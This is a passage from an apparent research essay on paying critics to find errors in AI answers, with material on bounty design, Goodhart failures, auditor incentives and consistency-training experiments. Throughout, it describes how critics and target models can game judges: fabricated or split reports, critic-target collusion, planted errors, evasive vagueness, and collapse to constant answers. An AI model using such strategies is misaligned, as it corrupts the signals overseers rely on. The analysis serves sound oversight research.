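| What the sponsor pays for | How a critic can earn more without helping | Failures |
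|---|---|---|
| Each report | Send anything that costs less to write than the fee | Fabrication |
| Each accepted report | Report easy slips, divide one error into several, or repeat a report under another name | Triviality, splitting, duplication |
| The severity of the error | Exaggerate the harm | Persuasion |
| The effect on the corrected answer | Arrange for a worse first answer, or argue for changes the judge happens to like | Planted errors, persuasion |
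| The best report only | Make the most dramatic allegation, or agree with rivals to share the prize | Persuasion, collusion |

If the sponsor pays for every report, even a perfect judge can't prevent gaming, because the verdict doesn't affect the payment. Paying only for accepted reports makes the verdict matter, but every real error then earns the same amount. If that amount is $100, a critic makes $10 on a deep error that takes $90 of work to find and $98 on a misplaced comma that takes $2. The critic can also file three reports for one false figure that appears in three sentences.

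The usual defence against duplication is to pay only the first critic to report an error. *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification*, a 2020 paper, describes duplicate submissions as a consequence of this first-come, first-served rule. Critics who work in parallel can't see one another's reports, so the second to report an error isn't paid for the work. The rule also favours critics who file quickly over those who check their reports first.

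Paying by severity discourages trivial reports. But if a minor error earns $100 and a severe one $1,000, an argument with a 10% chance of getting a minor error upgraded to severe gains the critic an average of $90. The judge now has to resist persuasion about how severe an error is as well as whether it exists.

If the sponsor pays for the improvement in the answer, trivial fixes such as correcting commas earn almost nothing. But the sponsor must then grade every answer before and after the correction, and critics can earn money by exploiting any weakness in the grading. A critic who can influence the first answer can also profit by making it worse. Such a critic might be a contractor who helps write the training data, or a copy of the target model that writes both the answer and the critique.

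A single large prize encourages critics to make dramatic claims, even false ones. Suppose the best report wins $1,000. A report of a minor but real error has little chance of winning, but a dramatic fabrication that the judge believes 5% of the time has an expected value of $48 after $2 in writing costs. The critics could also agree to split the prize, which would leave each of them little reason to search hard.

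Critics can also collude with the target. In the debate training that Kenton and colleagues used, the answerer's and critic's scores always add up to one, which gives some protection because the pair can't raise their total by staging an error. A separate bonus for the critic removes this protection. If the critic gains $100 from an accepted report and the target loses only $40, each staged error earns them $60 to share.

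### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failures. These break the link between the payment and its purpose in different ways, so the remedies differ.

Regressional failure can occur without dishonesty. The measure is the goal plus some random error, so selecting the highest scores also tends to select critiques whose errors raised their scores. If a judge's scores vary as much from error as from real quality, and both follow a bell curve, a critique that scores 10 points above average will typically be only 5 points better than average. Training that reinforces the top-scoring critiques will therefore reinforce some that the judge overrated, so persuasion can begin without anyone intending it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this is the easiest kind of failure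 to handle, since a statistician can discount high scores. Doing so requires an estimate of the judge's error, which the sponsor usually has to pay better judges to provide.

The damage also depends on how large the judge's rare mistakes are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. Pushing the measure too far merely stops helping in the weak form of Goodhart's law, but does harm in the strong form, which long tails favour. A judge who is often slightly wrong may therefore be safer than one who is usually right but occasionally gives a terrible critique full marks.

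Extremal failure happens when a measure moves outside the range in which it used to work. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it can tolerate. The number of accepted reports may be a fair guide to how much critics have helped when they file three or four on an answer, but if payment pushes the number to 200, most will be trivial or split off from other reports. A cap on paid reports keeps the count within its useful range, but gives critics no reason to report errors beyond the cap.

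In causal failure, the sponsor improves the measure without advancing the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so length predicts quality, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. Similarly, accurate answers may draw few accepted criticisms, but training a model to draw few of them could produce vaguer answers that are no more accurate. A developer who has questions with known answers could detect this by testing accuracy separately.

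Adversarial failure involves another party with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant call one form the "cobra effect", after a possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. Planted errors fit this form exactly. Fabrication, duplication and collusion are also adversarial failures.

The four kinds of failure overlap, because a paid critic can deliberately exploit any of the three non-adversarial ones. A critic who files 200 reports about commas, knowing that the sponsor counts reports, is using an extremal failure for an adversarial purpose. This makes the statistical remedies less reliable, since a discount based on the judge's average error is too small for a critic who seeks out the judge's worst errors. The 2022 scaling paper says that adversarial failure was not expected in its experiments because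 the models were too weak for such strategies, and it warns against extrapolating its results to stronger models.

### How the target model adapts

The target can reduce its penalty by making fewer errors, or by making fewer claims that critics can check. For example, "The drug cut deaths by 12% in a 2019 trial" gives a critic a number, a date and a direction to check, while "Some evidence suggests that the drug may help certain patients" gives almost nothing. If training penalises only accepted criticisms, the vaguer answer may well score better, although it is less useful.

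False criticisms strengthen this pressure. Suppose the target scores +1 for an answer that survives criticism, −1 for one that doesn't, and 0 for declining to answer. If its answer is correct and one critic submits a fabricated error that the judge has a 20% chance of accepting, the target's expected score is 0.6, so answering is still better than declining. Now suppose five critics each submit a different fabrication, the judge's mistakes are independent, and one accepted report is enough to fail the answer. The answer survives only 33% of the time, for an expected score of −0.34. The target now does better by declining, even when it is certain to be right, so adding critics under a poor judge can train a model not to answer.

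A solver can learn to decline almost every question even without any critics, as Agarwal and colleagues found in experiments that trained only the solver.

A penalty for declining is the obvious remedy, but it encourages guessing. With a perfect judge and the scores above, a target should answer whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right. If it loses half a point for declining, that threshold falls to 25%. A sponsor could instead pay critics to report vagueness, but this encourages trivial reports because nearly any answer could be more specific. Agarwal and colleagues give each outcome its own value. In one of their examples, a correct answer that the auditor leaves alone is worth 1.0 to the developer, declining is worth 0.1, and an error that the auditor misses is worth −1.0. The scheme can't supply these values, which are the developer's judgement of what matters.

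### Paying auditors who find nothing

A target may also adapt to the quality of its critic. Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, studied this in a model of AI companies and the auditors who inspect them. An auditor first chooses whether to invest in good tools. Investing lowers its payoff by 1 unit but lets it catch 60% of unsafe behaviour, and without the tools it catches none. The companies see this choice before they decide whether to be safe. The government can't tell the two kinds of auditor apart, so it can't subsidise only the good ones.

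Suppose the government pays auditors 1.2 units for each unsafe company they catch, which Bova et al. call an "Adversarial Incentive". If companies behave safely only under good auditors, a good auditor catches no unsafe companies, so it earns no bounty and loses 1 unit, while a poor auditor breaks even. A larger bounty makes no difference, because the good auditor still has no catches. In simulations where 50 auditors and 50 companies imitated their more successful peers, auditors stopped investing, and companies behaved as they would have without auditors. Companies therefore stayed unsafe in the cases where society would have preferred safety but competition favoured taking the risk.

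Their alternative, "Vigilant Incentives", pays every auditor 1.2 units and takes the money back if the auditor misses unsafe behaviour. With the same companies, a good auditor keeps the payment and ends 0.2 units ahead, while a poor one loses it and ends with zero. Good auditors became common in the simulations, but some grew complacent once companies were behaving safely, and unsafe behaviour then returned.

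The remedy has drawbacks. The government pays all the auditors, even when there is nothing to find, and it needs its own way to discover what they missed. If the payment is too high, auditors slow companies down when the risks are small and society would prefer speed. If the payment is only just sufficient, it can fail when companies are unsafe whatever the auditor does, because a good auditor then expects to keep only 36% of its payment, which doesn't cover the cost of investing.

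Bova et al. don't apply the warning to ordinary software bounties. A company runs such a bounty voluntarily, nobody punishes it for the flaws hunters find, and better hunters tend to earn more. Bova et al. think the problem could arise if a regulator penalised companies based on bounty results. Training a target against a paid critic resembles that regulated case, since each accepted criticism lowers the target's reward. If the target learns to avoid the errors that a good critic would catch, a critic paid only for catches loses its incentive to stay good. Lechner and colleagues propose penalising critics for letting refutable answers pass. This resembles the Vigilant rule and also depends on someone finding out what the critic missed.

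### Questions with known answers

One way to test whether a critic is really checking is to plant errors and see whether the critic reports them. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows why this matters more as models improve. It considers a person who checks an AI system's work and can save effort by approving everything. If the system is nearly always right, approving everything is nearly always right too, so payment for accurate results hardly rewards checking.

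In a simple version of their model, a checker who makes effort e, between 0 and 1, catches that fraction of the errors at a personal cost of e²/2 dollars. Suppose the sponsor wants half the errors caught and pays a fixed sum for each correct result. The sum has to be $5 if the system is wrong 10% of the time, $50 if it is wrong 1% of the time, and $500 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time, although the effort costs the checker only about 12 cents in each case. Yin and colleagues prove that under any rule that bases payment only on the accuracy of the results, including rules that use random spot checks, the payment needed grows without limit as errors become rarer.

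As a model improves and its errors become rarer, the bounty for each error has to rise to cover the cost of honest criticism. The total bill need not grow sharply, because the bounty is paid only for errors caught. If reading an answer carefully costs a critic $10 and one answer in ten contains an error, a $100 bounty covers the work. If one in 1,000 does, the bounty has to be $10,000. The larger bounty also makes false criticism more tempting. At $10,000, if a judge accepts 5% of fabrications, each one is worth $498 on average, and the penalty needed to deter them rises to about $524.

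Yin and colleagues propose making the AI system wrong on purpose in a small share of tasks and paying a bonus to checkers who correct those errors. In the simple version above, planting errors in 5% of tasks with a $10 bonus produces the same half effort. This costs an average of 25 cents per task, however accurate the system is.

The planted errors must look like natural ones, or checkers will learn to recognise them and make an effort only on those. Reusing the system's past mistakes helps, but the sponsor needs a stock of them. A sponsor can also plant answers known to be correct, to catch critics who invent errors. A critic who attacks 10% of correct answers has a 35% chance of escaping detection if ten are planted, but only a 0.5% chance if 50 are.

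Such calculations assume that the critic behaves the same way regardless of the test. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) analysed what happens when people who label training data know they must pass a test to earn a bonus. If their effort were fixed, adding test questions would reduce mistaken verdicts exponentially. But a longer test is more predictable, so they can cut back to just enough effort to pass. The sponsor's loss from being unable to observe effort then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions. Going from 100 questions to 400 cuts that loss by a little more than half.

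Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred questions with clear answers that look like the rest of the work. In their experiment with 90 annotators, such questions separated accurate annotators from inaccurate ones better than obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option". This supports using them to choose whom to trust, but it doesn't show that they made anyone work harder. The two criteria can also conflict, because the questions with the clearest answers tend to be easy, and a critic who passes them may still fabricate on hard ones.

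If nobody knows the answers, a sponsor can compare critics with one another. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) proposes rewarding models for verdicts that are informative about a peer's verdicts, as measured by the determinant of a table that counts each combination of verdicts. Suppose two critics each judge ten answers. They agree that four are wrong and four are right, and each calls a different one of the remaining two wrong. The determinant is 4 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 15. A critic who calls every answer wrong earns no reward, because one row of the table is empty and the determinant is zero.

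The paper proves that a critic earns the most by reporting truthfully when its peer is also truthful. But two critics who agree to flag every answer that begins with a vowel would also match perfectly, and two copies of a model with the same misconception might too.

### Invalid reports in bounty programmes

Critics can also send bad reports without meaning to deceive anyone, because checking takes time. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) models hunters who divide their time between finding possible software flaws and validating them. Suppose a hunter has ten possible flaws, two of them real. Sending all ten earns two bounties, while validating them first and sending only the real ones earns the same amount for more work. If there is no penalty for invalid reports, the hunter therefore does best to spend no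 time on validation, whatever the bounty, and the organisation has to read the eight invalid reports.

They compared three remedies. An accuracy threshold admits only hunters whose past reports were mostly valid. A rate limit caps the number of reports in a given period. Their "validation reward", in the version they analysed, is a deduction for each invalid report, like f in the payoff model.

In Laszka and colleagues' example with identical hunters, the best accuracy threshold increased the organisation's net benefit by 70%, the best rate limit by 55% and the best deduction by 69%. When they added a second type of hunter who was worse at validation, the gains fell to 31%, 13% and 52% respectively. The deduction then did best because each type could choose how much checking was worth its time, whereas a threshold holds everyone to the same standard. They chose the numbers in these examples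 for illustration, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages.

Each remedy can also reduce the number of valid reports. A rate limit that is much too strict can leave the organisation worse off than having no limit, and if bounties are very low, any of the three remedies can drive hunters away. The bounty platform HackerOne reported that invalid reports fell from 54% of submissions to about 25% after it introduced accuracy requirements and rate limits. Those figures don't measure how many valid reports the rules prevented.

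Laszka and colleagues mention an earlier proposal to charge hunters for the cost of processing their reports, which they thought would deter too many people. Some platforms have since moved closer to such a charge. According to Oyama and colleagues, the platform Cantina takes a deposit with each submission, keeps it for spam and low-effort AI reports, and refunds it when it rejects a report made in good faith. The refund spares honest critics who turn out to be wrong, but the judge must also decide whether a rejected report was made in good faith, and can get that wrong too. If the judge recognises only half of rejected fabrications as spam, the deposit has to exceed $45 to deter as much as a $22.50 penalty charged on every rejected fabrication.

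Requiring proof has a different drawback. Oyama and colleagues cite GitGuardian, a security firm that reported leaked private keys but was not paid because the reviewers wanted a demonstration that would have amounted to an attack.

Oyama and colleagues also modelled how such rules affect the software company that the rules are supposed to protect. Skilled researchers and attackers race to find the same flaws, but the platform's rules burden only the researchers. In the main example, stricter rules reduce the number of researchers from about 26 to 9. The company spends less on reading reports and paying bounties but suffers more break-ins. It gains overall only if reports are expensive enough to process, and that threshold rises with the damage a break-in would do. Each remaining researcher wins more often, so a platform that tracks success per researcher would see an improvement even though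 fewer flaws were found.

The model probably understates the value of the rules, because their main benefit is deterring worthless reports and the model includes none. It also assumes that the bounty is fixed. In the main example, a company that can adjust the bounty never gains from the stricter rules, because it can reduce the number of researchers by paying less. Oyama and colleagues conclude that a filter aimed directly at worthless reports would be better than a barrier for everyone, provided it rarely rejects genuine ones. Wrongful rejections lower what honest researchers can expect to earn, so they also act as a barrier.

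## Experiments that measure and repair a model's contradictions

Researchers have trained language models to contradict themselves far less often, at least on the kinds of contradiction they trained against. This has rarely made the models more accurate, and some became consistent by giving answers unrelated to the truth. The researchers' own programs found the contradictions in these experiments, not paid outside critics, so the results show what happens when a developer acts on contradictions, but not whether payment would get people to find more.

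### Searching for contradictions

Fluri and colleagues started with chess because the best programs play better than any person, so nobody can check their judgement of a difficult position. But the rules still determine how the correct ratings of some positions relate to each other. For example, if a position has no pawns and neither player can castle, rotating the board doesn't change who should win, so a program should rate both versions the same.

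Leela Chess Zero, one of these programs, rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Across 200,000 random positions, rotating or reflecting the board changed the rating by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a move, but after that move its estimate fell to zero.

Fluri and colleagues then replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the positions that produce the largest disagreements and varies them to look for larger ones. Disagreements above 0.75 appeared in about 1 in 10,000 random positions, but in 8 to 20 in 10,000 of the algorithm's positions. Disagreements above 0.05 became rarer, falling from 15% of random positions to about 9% of the algorithm's. Paying a critic by the size of a contradiction also favors large ones, so the critic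 might report fewer contradictions but more serious ones.

Targeted search also worked on a model that predicts whether a legal case involves a human rights violation. When Fluri and colleagues reworded a randomly chosen fact, the prediction flipped only if it was already close to 50%. Rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily flipped half of its "no violation" predictions. They found that fact by looking inside the model, which an outside critic usually can't do.

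For forecasts, they tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models in 2023. The probabilities a model gives to an event and its negation should add up to 1. The sum was off by more than 0.2 in 53% of GPT-3.5-turbo's pairs, but only 11% of GPT-4's. The gap was smaller on a harder test, which checked the probabilities of two events against the probability of each given the other. GPT-3.5-turbo failed seriously in 69% of cases and GPT-4 in 59%. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B, a newer open model from OpenAI, was also less consistent on more complicated relations. It did worse when questions linked two stocks or several days than when they concerned one stock on one day.

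Andrews and Sarkar also produced contradictions by adding irrelevant remarks to the questions. Some remarks, such as a user's admittedly uninformed guess of "around 70%", made the model's forecasts several times less consistent. A critic paid for each contradiction could therefore earn more by adding such remarks. The contradictions would be real, but fixing them might do little for people whose questions don't include such remarks.

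### Measuring contradictions and comparing them with accuracy

Paleka and colleagues measure a contradiction among a model's probabilities by the largest profit a trader in a market could guarantee from it, whatever happens. The trader may replace each of the model's probabilities with a new one. For each question, the trader then receives the logarithm of the new probability of what happened, minus the logarithm of the old one.

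Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. The trader does best by changing these to about 0.45 and 0.55. If the claim is true, the trader loses 0.107 on the first change and gains 0.117 on the second. If it is false, the trader gains 0.096 and loses 0.086. The profit is about 0.01 either way. In general, if the model gives *a* to the claim and *b* to its negation, the guaranteed profit is

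V = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

This measure gives more weight to contradictions near 0 and 1. The sums of the pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) both differ from 1 by 0.1, but the second pair has a profit of 0.057, more than five times that of the first. A model that gives the negation a 1% chance should give the claim 99%, not 89%, and an 11% risk of being wrong is very different in practice from a 1% risk.

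Paleka and colleagues counted a test as failed if the profit was at least 0.01. By that standard, o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the negation tests built from questions on forecasting websites.

They then checked whether the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate, using events that had since been decided. The correlation between the trader's average profit and the Brier score was 0.62 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions generated from news articles. Lower is better for both measures. A second consistency measure, which compares contradictions with the random variation expected from a forecaster that samples possible futures, correlated more strongly with the Brier score, at 0.85 and 0.66.

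Some of this correlation probably reflects general ability. The models' error rates on a multiple-choice exam of college subjects also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38, only slightly below the correlations for the trader's profit. Andrews and Sarkar's results suggest that models may also gain little accuracy from becoming more consistent. Across their 15 models, the guaranteed profit varied by a factor of about 100, but the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

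Two models can also be equally accurate but differ in consistency. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini on 350 families of logically related questions. Both answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly. GPT-5.4 was consistent across 86.6% of the families, but GPT-5.4-mini across only 60.3%, with most trouble on rewordings that added or moved a "not".

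### Correcting the answers without retraining

The trader's new probabilities are consistent with each other, so a developer can use them as corrected forecasts. Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, a system that does this with GPT-4o-mini. When someone asks a question, the system writes a related one, such as its negation, gets the model's forecast for both, and returns the corrected forecast for the original question.

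One correction may not be enough. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to three wordings of the same question. If the system corrects the first wording against the second and the second against the third, it returns about 0.55 and 0.65, which still disagree. Paleka and colleagues therefore applied the correction up to four times, each time to the previous round's output. Contradictions between a claim and its negation and contradictions between paraphrases both shrank with each round. A version that corrected for both kinds of contradiction reduced both.

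However, the correction did not reliably make the forecasts more accurate or improve their consistency on other kinds of test. Fluri and colleagues had found a similar lack of transfer when they instructed GPT-4 to write the opposite of each question and answer both together. Serious negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but serious paraphrase failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

The lack of any gain in accuracy is compatible with the trader's guaranteed profit, which requires an improvement only in the total score for all the related questions. ArbitrageForecaster returns an answer to just one of them, and that answer can get worse. If a model gives 0.5 to a true claim and 0.6 to its negation, the correction lowers the probability of the true claim to 0.45. The forecast for the negation improves by slightly more, but the user doesn't see that forecast. The guaranteed gain is also small,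 about 0.0025 on the pair's average Brier score in this example.

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) tried a similar correction on a small language model, moving its answers to the nearest consistent set. Accuracy rose from 53% to 61% on pairs made of a claim and its negation, but fell from 50% to 47% on pairs made of one question worded two ways. Making the two answers agree can move the better one towards the worse one.

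Andrews and Sarkar nearly eliminated GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions by asking all 14 related questions about a stock in a single request. They compared requests by consistency, so we can't tell from this whether the forecasts improved. The result suggests that the model can work out consistent answers when it is given all the questions together. But people usually ask one question at a time, in separate conversations, so they would still get inconsistent answers.

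### The forecaster that always says 50%

A critic who uses only the negation and paraphrase tests will never earn a fee from a model that answers 50% to every question. The critic can expose the inconsistency by asking how likely each of three candidates is to win an election, when exactly one of them must win. The model gives each a 50% chance, for a total of 150%. A trader who sells a 50-cent ticket on each candidate, which pays $1 if that candidate wins, collects $1.50, pays out $1 and keeps 50 cents whoever wins.

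If the developer corrects the model by giving each candidate one chance in three, the contradiction disappears and the average Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.22 whoever wins. With ten candidates, at one chance in ten each, it would improve from 0.25 to 0.09. All the improvement comes from the number of candidates, which the critic's question revealed, and none from information about who will win. A sponsor who saw the score fall this far could easily conclude that the model had become better at predicting the winner.

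A model that answers 0.5 to every question passes some of Paleka and colleagues' ten tests and fails others. The table shows its result on each test, and the correlation they found between failing that test and forecasting badly.

| Test | Always 50% | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation sum to 1 | Passes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrases get the same answer | Passes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
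| A claim is no likelier than what it implies | Passes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | Passes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| "P and Q" is within the limits set by P and Q | Passes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| "P or Q" is within the limits set by P and Q | Passes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| P equals its weighted average given Q and given not Q | Passes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| "P or Q" equals P plus "Q without P" | Fails | 0.20 | 0.63 |
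| P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | Fails | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three claims | Fails | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The three tests that the 50% forecaster fails have an average correlation with forecasting error of 0.63 on the website questions and 0.70 on the news questions. For the seven that it passes, the averages are 0.41 and 0.03. The difference could be partly chance, since there are only ten tests and a small set of models. But a test is plausibly a better measure of accuracy if a model can't pass it by giving probabilities near 50%. A sponsor who pays for contradictions should probably pay more for those that involve conditional probabilities or sets of exclusive outcomes.

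Adding harder tests can't completely solve the problem, because a forecaster will pass any consistency test if it lists every possible combination of outcomes and gives each the same probability. Those forecasts use no information about the outcomes beyond which ones are possible.

Extreme confidence can also hide ignorance. Dragonevskiy put related questions to Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, in the same format and found almost no contradictions when he took the median. But the model gave probabilities near 0 or 1 to almost everything, including claims about fictional entities. The median also concealed differences between subjects. The model was close to perfectly consistent on capital cities but very inconsistent on the heights of mountains and the lengths of rivers, which it had learned less well.

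### Training a model to contradict itself less

Retraining a model for consistency can produce a model much like the 50% forecaster. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about medical images. When the researchers trained it only to give the same answer to paraphrased questions, it learned to answer "Yes" to every question. Its answers to paraphrases matched almost perfectly, but its accuracy fell to chance. The researchers then added a second term to the training objective to reward correct answers.

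Dragonevskiy's experiments come closest to training a model against a paid critic of its contradictions, although the critic is a program. He trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small language model, on facts with known answers. He also penalized some copies by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. The trader could bet on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim posed in Russian and in English.

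In the first experiment, the penalty almost eliminated contradictions between claims and their negations, but two of the four training runs did no better than chance on questions that require a chain of comparisons (if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, is A taller than C?). Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse: answering 0.5 to everything, and giving extreme answers that agreed with each other but not with the facts.

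He then added a penalty, which he calls an anchor, based on the Brier score of the trader's claims whose truth was known. The table shows the average results. The contradiction columns give the trader's guaranteed profit per dollar staked, which can't exceed 0.5.

| Training | Contradictions, negation | Contradictions, Russian and English | Accuracy on new facts | Accuracy on chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
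| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55% | 73% |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% | 94% |
| Facts and trader | 0.003 | 0.043 | 79% | 70% |
| Facts, trader and anchor | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% | 91% |

With the anchor, the trader made the model much more consistent without measurably changing its accuracy. The differences in accuracy between the second and fourth rows are within the variation between runs. The gain in accuracy over the untrained model came from training on facts, which on its own made the model slightly less consistent. A developer who wanted both consistency and accuracy therefore needed both the trader and the training on facts.

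Dragonevskiy also tested the anchor without the trader. The anchor alone cut contradictions between claims and their negations to 0.118, since a model that learns the truth about a claim and about its negation will tend to make them agree. It didn't help at all with contradictions between Russian and English, which averaged 0.137 and required the trader to reduce.

He offers a reason why ordinary training leaves such contradictions in place. Suppose half the writers of the training text believe a claim and half deny it, and 70% of the believers write in one style while 70% of the deniers write in another. A model that predicts the text perfectly will give the claim a 70% chance when a question comes in the first style and 30% when it comes in the second, because a writer's style is evidence of what the writer believes. But a user's choice of style isn't evidence of whether the claim is true,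 and a trader can buy a bet on the claim at 30 cents in the second style and sell it at 70 cents in the first. More text of the same kind won't help, because the model already predicts it perfectly.

Training against the trader carried over to new material better than ArbitrageForecaster's corrections had. The trained models were more consistent on new claims and on chains of comparisons that the trader had never bet on, but in the first experiment they were no more consistent than the untrained model on conjunctions. Dragonevskiy repeated the training on Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model. When tested with an unfamiliar phrase for "not", the trained model was less consistent than with the familiar phrase, but still about 24 times more consistent than a model trained on facts alone.

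In another version, the trader was a small neural network that had to learn which bets were worth making. Half the bets were decoys, which paired claims that only appeared related and so could never guarantee a profit. The share of its budget that the network spent on genuine contradictions rose from about half to 75%, although nobody told it which were genuine. The decoys resemble fabricated critiques, except that a false allegation could not earn anything here.

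The method was less stable on Qwen2.5-7B, where one of four runs collapsed and another narrowly missed the stability target. Four further runs with different settings went well. These results come from one author, have not had outside peer review, and are limited to small models and questions built from templates. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on the long, free-form answers people get from a chatbot.

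Some evidence also suggests that training for accuracy can improve consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who rewarded a model for forecasting real events well, without training it for consistency. On Paleka and colleagues' tests, a trader could then make less profit from the model's inconsistent forecasts. Dragonevskiy got a different result when he trained on facts alone, possibly because his models learned to answer yes or no, whereas a forecaster has to learn to state sensible probabilities. If Chandak and colleagues' result holds more widely, a sponsor with a supply of known outcomes may do better to train on those than to pay critics to find contradictions.

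### Revising an answer after criticism

A model can also change its answer after reading an objection, without further training. This is common in round-table debates, where several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers, and answer again before voting. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed when such discussion should help.

In their model, a copy's belief is a set of weights on the possible answers. Suppose a copy has a weight of 6 on the right answer and a total of 4 on the wrong ones, so it has a 60% chance of answering correctly. It then reads five answers from copies that are also right 60% of the time, and adds 1 to the weight on an answer each time it reads that answer. On average, three are right and two are wrong, so the weights become 9 and 6, and the chance of answering correctly is still 60%.

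The discussion gives the copy more evidence of what its peers think, but no reason to think they are right. Its expected accuracy changes only if it can judge the arguments it reads. Suppose it also adds a weight of 5 based on its own critique of those arguments, with 4 of that on the right answer. Its total weight on the right answer is then 13 out of 20, or 65%. In general, the expected change is

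(weight the critique puts on the right answer − weight it would put there by following the old belief) / total weight after the round

Here accuracy rises by (4 − 3)/20, or 5 percentage points. If the critique had put only 2 of its 5 units on the right answer, accuracy would have fallen by 5 points instead. Persuasive but false criticism is therefore worse than none, even if the model gives it the same weight as accurate criticism.

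The formula assumes that the other copies are on average as accurate as the one reading them. A weak model that drew on stronger ones could improve without any critique of its own. The formula also implies that later rounds help less, because the total weight grows and the same amount of good criticism has less effect. The copies also read increasingly similar material and their answers become more alike, so voting corrects fewer mistakes. The copies would agree more but might be no more accurate.

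Liu and colleagues tried to train a model to critique better. The model solved a mathematics problem several times, then saw two of its own solutions and decided on a final answer. It earned a reward if that answer was correct. The method worked better when the two solutions reached different answers. They compared the trained model with one that had learned only from solving problems directly.

For Qwen3-8B-Base, the largest of the three models tested, debate didn't help without this training. Five copies got 54.2% of the problems right by majority vote and 53.6% after a round of debate, averaged over four sets of mathematics problems. With the training, debate raised accuracy from 56.7% to 61.6%. The smaller models gained less, and on one set of problems debate still lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base, from 87.0% to 85.9%. On most of the problem sets, accuracy rose in the first few rounds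 and then declined.

Liu and colleagues measured accuracy but did not test whether the models contradicted themselves less on related questions. The training also depended on an answer key to determine whether the model had been right to change its answer. Without one, the reward would have to come from a judge, which would again make judge hacking possible.

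## Experiments that train critics by reward

Researchers have used rewards to train critics that find more bugs than experienced programmers, but the results depend heavily on what the critics are rewarded for. Critics rewarded only when the revised answer was right didn't learn to tell right answers from wrong ones reliably. Critics rewarded for covering the points in a human critique learned to make far too many points. Most of the tasks had known answers, so the researchers could notice when the reward rose but the criticism didn't improve. They mostly counted errors found and answers corrected, not contradictions.

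### CriticGPT and planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT in 2024, largely on code in which contractors had planted bugs. They asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this requirement, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

Each contractor then ranked four critiques of the broken code, three written by models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. Since the contractor knew what the bug was, they could fairly easily tell whether a critique had caught it. Contractors agreed about this much more often than about whether a critique was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. When McAleese and colleagues left the planted bugs out of the training data, the critics became much worse at finding both planted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect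 that raters with no known bug to look for disagreed too often to provide a useful reward.

CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers, drawn from the contractors OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on a typical review. McAleese and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT without the special training would need about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to match CriticGPT. They also trained a classifier to recognise altered code. On the tenth of cases where the classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time.

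Part of this advantage came from making more comments. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' lower catch rate mainly to their shorter reviews, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries. But both ChatGPT and CriticGPT invented problems and raised nitpicks much more often than the contractors. CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still describe its rate as "quite high". Raters nonetheless preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time on natural bugs.

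CriticGPT also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Rewarding a critic for finding planted errors may therefore make it good at finding only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

### Choosing how much to report

Reward training alone made CriticGPT cautious. Its claims were more often true than ChatGPT's, but on natural bugs its critiques could be less comprehensive. To correct for this, McAleese and colleagues ran a search each time CriticGPT wrote a critique.

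The search forces the critic to begin by quoting a passage from the answer, which it then has to comment on. It generates four continuations, keeps the two with the highest predicted ratings, and forces each of these to quote another passage. After four rounds there are 28 candidate critiques. The search picks the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + bonus × number of quoted passages

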